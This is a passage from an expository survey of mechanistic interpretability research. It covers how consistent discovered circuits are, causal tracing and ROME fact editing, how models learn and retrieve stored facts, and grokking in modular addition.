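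Makou and colleagues looked for the problem in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task is the literal copying that induction heads perform. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model must then produce the target word. They built five versions of the task, all with the same rule. Four each use words of a different frequency, from rare to common, and the fifth draws words in proportion to their frequency.

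They ran ACDC three times on each version in each model, with fresh words every time, which gave 75 circuits. To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare words were also larger. Someone who extracted one circuit per band could easily conclude that the model has a special mechanism for copying rare words.

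Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute. Their simplest evidence comes from running each circuit on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on others. But circuits from the rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

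They also started from the edges present in all five versions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how far the benefit carried over:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band's own prompts}}.$$

For Pythia-1.4B, the efficiency is 73.3 points divided by 75.6, or 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%. But in every model, the gain matches the entire gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. The researchers report elsewhere that edges found in only one version add almost nothing, so the added sets probably included edges that some other bands share. That would make broad transfer less surprising.

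The shared core is more convincing. Edges found in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five recovered much less, only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. This would be expected if ACDC often has to choose among interchangeable connections. The core also contains most of the previous-token and induction heads, so it looks like the familiar copying mechanism.

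In a further test, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They used the layer where copying worked best, which was usually near the end of the network. By then the stream may already hold the answer, so the test shows that late layers read out rare and common words alike but gives little evidence about how earlier layers found them.

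### Source-level and edge-level scores

Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head H to component X but not the edges from H to Y and Z. An edge-level evaluation gives X the clean output of H and gives Y and Z the corrupted one. A source-level evaluation gives all three the clean output, because H belongs to the circuit. Most circuit studies use something like source-level evaluation, which lets signals flow along edges excluded during the search.

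Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five versions at both source level and edge level. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher at source level. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 97% at source level and 12% at edge level. A source-level score can therefore make a circuit that lacks most of its necessary connections look nearly perfect. Two such circuits would both seem faithful, and a researcher might mistake the difference between them for a difference in mechanism. The shared edges form a deliberately incomplete circuit, so these figures don't mean that published faithfulness scores are too high by the same amount.

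### A task with two real rules

Finding no difference in computation means little unless the tests can detect one, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token selects the rule. With one cue, the model must find the query token's earlier occurrence and copy the token after it. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

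Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads from the upper three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks from the same layers did the reverse. The two rules therefore relied on different parts of those six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between rules was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

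The tests can therefore detect a large difference but could miss a subtler one, and the researchers accept that this control is artificial. They note that their circuits keep each edge at every token position or at none, so the tests could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. The tests would also miss differences among the features inside a component.

They repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement. Transfer efficiency was 94–99% across bands matched for word length, and the edges shared by most circuits again recovered nearly all the accuracy. But the advantage of rare-word circuits mostly reversed, which suggests it was specific to the copying task. Both experiments used Pythia models and varied only word frequency.

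### When the analysis changes

Mahale (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of whether two competent auditors would give the same account of one model. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task of picking the right name, and varied seven settings, including the ablation, the metric and the size threshold. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

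The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common summary was that the behaviour happens in early layers (41% of circuits), and the next most common was that it happens in late layers (28%). Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers dominated, 27% of pairs differed. Random circuits of equal size differed more often, in 38% of pairs, so the discovered circuits carry some information.

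Mahale argues that phantom specialisation can't explain this, because the circuits got different sentences right. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Two unrelated circuits that are each right on 72% of sentences would both be right or both be wrong on 59.7% of them by chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3%, which gives a kappa of (0.603 − 0.597)/(1 − 0.597) = 0.015, essentially zero.

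This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the least accurate size group averaged 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing between two names. Circuits that can't do the task have no mechanism for it to compare. Kappa was also close to zero for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, but at that accuracy it depends mainly on the few sentences each circuit gets wrong. Two circuits could use the same method but fail on different sentences because each ablation disrupts something different.

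Makou and colleagues' circuits might score no better on kappa. In the models above 70 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, and unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree on roughly 77–92%. So kappa doesn't show that one study found interchangeable circuits and the other did not. Mahale's result still means that an auditor can't present a single circuit as the explanation without also stating the settings that produced it.

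### Circuits made to differ

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits. They used learned masks on GPT-2, and after finding one circuit they added a penalty for reusing its edges. For the name task, this gave two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each 100% accurate with every other edge set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%.

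By the usual tests, each circuit is both sufficient and necessary. Yet the model fails without the second circuit, even though it still contains 1,062 of the first circuit's 1,158 edges. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are vital, or the remaining parts interfere with one another when so many connections are missing. In either case, a drop in accuracy is a poor guide to which edges the intact model relies on.

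Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms are active at once in ordinary use. Their experiments show only that GPT-2 contains many subnetworks that can each do the task alone. Those subnetworks may not all be active normally, because learned masks can create a working circuit by removing whatever would have interfered with it.

Their smallest circuit may be an example. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The small circuit keeps nothing that would direct the head's attention, so the head probably attends evenly across the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more, and the circuit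 would pick "Mary".

If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, and the 2022 experiment that repeated "Mary" can test whether GPT-2 does the same. When both names appear twice, counting can't favor either one. GPT-2 still chose correctly in more than 76% of those sentences, so counting can't be its whole method. The three-edge circuit and the original 26 heads are therefore incompatible accounts of the computation, and accuracy on the standard sentences can't distinguish between them.

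### Subsets of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) took groups of 12 MLP neurons from recent small models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. One group was chosen because zeroing its neurons hurt answers about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model needs, but apparently no information about the particular city.

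A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When Yavuz patched in activations from the question of who the main character is, the answer shifted to Simba. Patching 12 neurons was enough to shift the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while patching 12 random neurons never shifted it. Often a few of the 12 were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each shifted the answer.

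Simple addition can produce this result. Suppose each of 12 neurons takes 0.5 off the margin. If the margin is 2, any five neurons will change the answer, so two separate groups of five both work. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Yavuz's neurons did combine roughly additively, and separate subsets appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the other 13. This pattern fits the additive explanation, although Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data. The subsets look like portions of one pooled effect, so the variety seems harmless.

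### Task, unit and test

The studies varied different things, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Study | What varied | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues, copying | Words in the prompt | 37–80%, depending on the model |
| Mahale, picking a name | Seven settings of the analysis | 4% for the median pair |
| Chen and colleagues, picking a name | A penalty on reusing edges | 4% for the chosen pair |

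The tasks differ in how many computations they allow. Literal copying has one rule, whereas GPT-2 handles the two name orders somewhat differently. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges above, they could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole name task, but they could still find one for each order separately. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) likewise conclude that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. So some of the variety among circuits for the name task is probably real.

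The choice of unit can reverse the result. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for every example of six tasks in five models. A median of 89% of each example's circuit belonged to the common circuit for its task when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, but only 4% did when they were single neurons. The coarse circuits were consistent partly because they were generic. Removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Consistency also depends on the checkpoint. In OLMo-2-1B, the reuse of parts across examples peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined.

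The choice of test probably matters most. When Li and Subramani scored components in two ways for the same task, the resulting circuits overlapped by 23%, less than the 56% overlap between circuits for different tasks scored the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an overlap of 8.6% after a change in how the analysis averaged scores and patched activations. Stricter targets make circuits more consistent. When Chen and colleagues required circuits to match GPT-2's full output distribution, not just its choice between two names, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 6% to 34%.

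Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence about whether the variety of circuits is harmless. A better check is to run each circuit on the other's inputs, with the ablation held fixed. If both still work, the remaining test is to find a sentence on which their proposed computations give different answers and see which answer the full model gives.

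## Where language models store and retrieve facts

A language model can copy a word or pick the right name using information in the prompt, but a fact such as the Space Needle's location has to come from its weights. Researchers have tried to find which weights hold such facts by patching activations and by editing the weights to change one fact at a time.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the clean residual stream at one token and layer at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

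The indirect effect of a state $h$ on the right answer $o$ is

$$IE = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. The importance of this site was a new finding. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. At the earlier site, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

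Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP blocks at the subject's last token in their noisy state and restored the residual stream as before. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did, so the MLP blocks in between are necessary for recall. This led the researchers to propose that middle-layer MLP blocks look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

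Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak when they swapped in a real name instead of adding noise, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of these effects. Tracing is also fairly coarse. Researchers tracing MLP blocks usually restore several neighbouring layers together, so a peak at one layer partly reflects the layers around it.

### Editing one fact

Causal tracing intervenes on activations, but the claim about where facts are stored concerns the model's weights. To test that claim, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering one weight matrix.

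ROME treats the matrix $W$, which turns the responses of an MLP block's neurons into the block's output, as a memory. The responses at the subject's last token are the key $k_*$, and the vector that should come out is the value $v_*$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which patterns of response are common, and the formula uses it to reduce the effect of the change on them. Suppose $W$ is the single row $(2, 3)$, the key is $(1, 1)$ and $C$ is the identity matrix. The memory then returns 5. To make it return 9, the formula adds 2 to each weight, which gives $(4, 5)$. The key $(1, -1)$ still returns −1, but the key $(1, 0)$ now returns 4 instead of 2. Editing a fact about one subject can therefore also change what the memory returns for subjects with similar keys.

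To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME averages the key over short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its predictions after "Space Needle is a" almost unchanged.

After each of 7,500 false facts was edited into GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one every time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more probable every time, but for similar subjects the true answer was more probable 40.4% of the time.

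On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to the site that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLP blocks in those layers store the facts, but that inference is sound only if editing elsewhere fails.

### Editing works where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing with editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, had already learned. They traced each fact, then edited it separately at nine layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that researchers normally edit, but editing within that range still changed them.

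They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong traced effect there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between traced effect and rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the traced effect raised this to only 94.8%.

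These figures make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and spreading the edit over several layers, as well as erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even when they trained the model to give the right answer from a noisy subject, which closely imitates causal tracing, the traced effect added only about 3 points.

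This shows that causal tracing is not a valid way to choose the layer for editing a particular fact. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored. Tracing still shows that the state at the subject's last token carries information about the answer. The match Meng and colleagues found between tracing and editing can also be correct, because they compared averages over many facts. Middle layers could be good places to edit in general, even if individual facts are not always easiest to edit where their own traces peak.

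Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits this idea. They applied GPT-2 XL's unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which token ranked highest. For "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for "South Africa") ranked highest at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked highest by layer 24. The model seems to reach the edited answer by a shortcut instead of the original route.

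Experiments on truthfulness, a broader behaviour than recalling a single fact, support the same caution. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the likely location of truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had little effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough on their own. A sufficiently good edit can create a behaviour in a place that had no special role in it, and the same problem arises when edits are used to locate facts.

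The location of an edit can still affect how well it works. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that selecting individual neurons gives more successful edits, with less damage to similar facts, than earlier methods that select layers by causal tracing. The best location also depends on how one adds the fact. ROME usually edits early or middle layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, instead taught Llama-3.1-8B new facts by training small additions to its early, middle or late layers. Late layers worked best of the three and early layers worked poorly, but training additions to every layer worked better than any of them.

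### The shortest path to "German"

Searching for a single peak is the wrong approach if a fact is spread over several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead looked for a minimal set of layers that must process a name before the model can give the answer. They explain the method with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

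They first find the point at which the model can stop processing the name. They copy the state at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into every later layer at the same position, so that it no longer changes. The point is the earliest layer they can copy from with the model still answering "German", which is layer 9 in this example.

They then test which earlier layers the name can skip, using a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Skipped layers receive the activations from the Gates prompt, while Merkel's state goes straight to the next layer on the path. When the state jumps from the embedding to layer 5, the model answers "English", so the jump is too long. When it jumps to layer 4, the model still answers "German". From there the state can jump to layer 8, skipping layers 5, 6 and 7.

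Hochman and colleagues ran this search on 2,000 facts in each of two models. They then repeated it without limiting where the path could end, to look for alternative paths.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the main path can end | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
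| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Given these results, most facts are probably not stored in a single layer. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths skipped no layers. Some layers on a path may hold no part of the fact and only put the name into a form that a later layer can use.

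The alternative paths require more cautious interpretation. They ended much deeper in the network, at layer 13.9 on average in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen, but their depth depends partly on the experiment. When the researchers held Merkel's state fixed in skipped layers instead of feeding in the Gates activations, LLaMA's alternative paths ended even later, at layer 17.7. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not use these paths at all in an ordinary run. Like the backup heads in GPT-2, they show what the network can do when an experimenter disturbs its usual computation.

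To explain the mismatch between tracing and editing, Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step in processing the name, even if the fact is not stored there. They did not edit any facts to test this. Their proposal also doesn't easily explain why ROME works as late as layer 25 of GPT-J, since the main paths in their own models usually end in the first quarter of the network.

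Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation for late edits. They let the model process the name through its whole main path, then replaced the name's states in all later layers with those from the other prompt. The model lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases, so later tokens evidently still read information from the name's position after the path has ended. An edit in one of those layers could change what they read without changing the original fact.

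### The same fact in different words

Tracing the same fact with different prompts can also give different layers. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings of a prompt about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These examples come from a demonstration of a software tool, not a systematic study, and the traces tended to fall in the same broad region.

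The first and third Eiffel Tower prompts are the most informative pair because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". A decoder can't use later words when it processes earlier ones, so the clean states at those three words are identical in the two prompts. Unless the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 came from the random noise, it must come from how the model uses those states when it processes the rest of the sentence. The traced layer can therefore differ even when the model looks up the subject in the same way.

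### Three phases of learning facts

Studying a model while it learns is another way to separate a stored fact from the means of retrieving it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute and, for each person, held back five for testing. A model could therefore do well on the test only if it had learned the facts and not just memorised sentences.

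The attributes were independent of one another, so the researchers could calculate the best possible loss for a model that knew nothing about any individual. With 500 equally likely employers, for instance, it is $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$. Any lower loss requires knowledge of particular people. Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which values each attribute can take, such as that an employer is one of the 500 companies. It reached the no-knowledge loss.
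2. The loss stayed at that level. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. The loss fell again as the model learned which values belonged to which person.

The same pattern appeared with other learning rates, with models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that during the plateau the transformer was learning where to attend. For the model to learn someone's birthplace, training has to send the prediction error back to the person's name, and the error that passes through the copied values is proportional to the attention weight on the name. A head with a weight of 0.01 on the name sends back one fiftieth of the signal it would send with a weight of 0.5. When the weight is small, the MLP blocks that could store the fact receive very little useful signal.

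### Giving a new run trained attention

They tested this with attention patching across training runs. They trained a reference model on biographies and saved checkpoints, then trained a second model on the same biographies from the same initial weights. At every layer, they replaced the second model's attention weights with those that one fixed checkpoint of the reference model computed for the same text. The rest of the second model trained normally.

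When the second model used attention from a checkpoint after the plateau, it had no plateau of its own. Attention from later checkpoints generally made learning faster, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau. However, attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than untrained attention. At that stage the first model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which help it guess a plausible city but not learn which city goes with which person.

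This shows that poor attention patterns hold back the learning of facts, and it is much better evidence than the rise in attention to names during the plateau. It is less clear that the trained patterns supply only a general route from the name to the answer. The reference checkpoint was trained on data about the same people, and after the plateau it knows something about them, so its attention could carry hints about individuals. Using attention from a reference model trained on different people would rule this out.

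A separate experiment by Zucchet and colleagues makes the general route more plausible. They trained a model on facts about a small group of people first and then on facts about everyone. This increased how much the model learned in total, most clearly when there were many people to learn about. Seeing the same few people often should shorten the plateau, and the attention learned on them would then be useful for the rest. Having some people appear more often throughout training also shortened the plateau, though too much imbalance led to overfitting.

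When researchers fine-tuned a finished model on facts about new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A toy network with a single MLP and no attention showed similar forgetting. Learning the new facts therefore seems to have damaged the stored associations while leaving the mechanism for retrieving them largely intact.

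### Learning the route before the fact

The opposite failure also occurs: a model can have a fact but be unable to retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned pairs of models in two stages. In the first, both models learned the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries, one only from statements ("The capital of A is B.") and the other from statements and four other forms, including a question and "Capital of A: B." In the second, both received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table shows how often Pythia-410M then produced the right new capital.

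| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both models had learned the new facts equally well by the first measure, and four times as much second-stage training did not help the first model with the list form in the second row. The difference must therefore come from the first stage, before either model had seen the new facts. The first-stage facts did not have to be about capitals, since the model answered 90.0% of the list requests after first-stage training on currencies.

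The last two rows show that the second model had not learned a fully general way to retrieve capitals. Success depended heavily on the last few words before the answer. Changing the end of a list request from a colon to "is" restored most of the first model's answers, so some of what Jang and colleagues call learning how to retrieve may be learning to treat a colon like the word "is".

They next examined the residual stream at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. When they replaced this state at layer 4 in failed list requests with the one from the corresponding statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A context state from a request about a different country raised it to 95.1%, so the state wasn't simply supplying the answer. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The reverse swap, from a list request into a statement, cut accuracy from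 99.7% to 2.3%.

Jang and colleagues also intervened during learning. While the model trained on ordinary statements about new capitals, they shifted its context state towards the one that a different form of request produces. They then tested it without the shift on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to construct the shift. Pythia-410M's accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with a random shift. This is direct evidence that the state during learning affects how the model can later retrieve the fact. The direction of the shift mattered less in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a random shift raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2% and the targeted one raised it to 99.3%.

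### What "where is the fact?" can mean

The location of a fact could mean the weights that store the association, the activations that carry it during a particular run, or the computation that brings it to the answer. Causal tracing addresses the activations, and Jang and colleagues' swaps address the computation. ROME shows where one can write a new association, which need not be where the old one was stored. The damage from fine-tuning is closer to evidence about the weights, but it points to MLP blocks in general, not to a particular layer.

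The distinction between storing and retrieving a fact also matters for deciding whether a model knows it. A wrong answer to one form of request doesn't show that the fact is missing, because the same weights may produce it when the wording changes. Similarly, an edit or a fine-tuning run that seems to have removed a fact may only have blocked one way of reaching it. Claims about where a fact is stored or whether it has been removed need testing on several forms of request, including ones with different final words.

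The synthetic experiments show that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it, but they provide less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. Zucchet and colleagues' biographies repeat the full name in every sentence, always put it before the attribute, and contain no facts that can be inferred from one another. Natural text lacks this regularity. It also mentions some people far more often than others, which shortened the plateau in their experiments. A large model could therefore learn general routes early from common names, and any plateau might not be visible in its total loss.

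Jang and colleagues started from pretrained models, which makes their setting more realistic, but they still trained those models on isolated facts in fixed templates. Pretraining made a large difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of list requests without any intervention on its context state, while Pythia-410M answered none. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions have been trained on many more ways of asking for a fact, so the gap between storing a fact and retrieving it may well be smaller in them.

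## How networks add numbers

A model can store the capital of each country separately, but there are too many possible sums to store them all. It could instead learn a general procedure, and arithmetic makes this easy to study because we know what correct procedures look like. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went further than any of the studies so far by reading what they consider a complete algorithm out of a small transformer's weights.

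### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to do modular addition with a modulus of $P = 113$. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

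The trained network treats each number as an angle. Its embedding matrix represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of trips round the circle it takes to count from 0 to $P$. The attention and MLP layers then produce the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

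For each candidate answer $c$, the output matrices compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

On a clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30°. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, with cosines 0.5 and 0 and sines −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, so the angle is 30°, or 1 o'clock. The scores for $c = 1$ and $c = 2$ are 1 and 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. A second wave with $k = 5$ gives 1 for $c = 1$ and −0.87 for $c = 2$. Adding it increases the gap between the right answer's total and the best wrong total from 0.13 to 1.

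The network used five such frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting all the other frequencies from the logits did no harm. The loss fell by 70%, though this was a small absolute change because it was already close to zero. When they instead removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing.

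The multiplication is the weakest part of the account. A standard MLP neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so it can't directly multiply $\cos(wa)$ by $\cos(wb)$. Nanda and colleagues showed that products of this kind closely fit the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons, but this doesn't show how the weights produce those products.

### Grokking and the two progress measures

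The network soon reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The network appears to learn the rule suddenly, long after it has memorised the training pairs.

To see whether the discovery was really sudden, Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits at each checkpoint as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, and computed two new losses:

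- Restricted loss keeps only the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It measures how well the network would do with the final procedure alone.
- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Measured on the training pairs, it shows how well the network would do by memorisation alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
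|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the ordinary losses hardly move for 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss rises, so the network increasingly relies on the trigonometric procedure for pairs it had already memorised. The test loss stays high because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the remnants of memorisation add noise that swamps the general procedure's output. Test performance improves sharply once training removes these remnants.

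Weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, seems to drive the change. Memorising thousands of pairs takes larger weights than using one procedure that covers them all, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) builds a general theory on this difference. Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and did not grok at all without some form of regularisation. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks also generalised faster when their architecture was changed to limit the geometry of their representations or to make them treat the two inputs alike. Both changes leave less room for memorisation.

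The two progress measures could only be built in hindsight, because they require knowing that the finished network works with waves in $a+b$ and which five frequencies it uses. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This measure needs less prior knowledge, but it rose sharply only during clean-up, so it would have given little warning. They acknowledge that they can't predict when a network will grok.

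The layers also develop at different times. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer in such networks usually becomes visibly organised before the embeddings settle. The order was similar in the toy induction head, where the output layer learned first.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure above the clock and argued that similar networks learn a different one. They used a modulus of 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two embeddings together, which amounts to taking the point halfway between them:

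$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This midpoint lies inside the circle, along a line at half the angle of the sum. The MLP then has to double the angle, which it can do without multiplying because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza, since each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. The score for each candidate becomes

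$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

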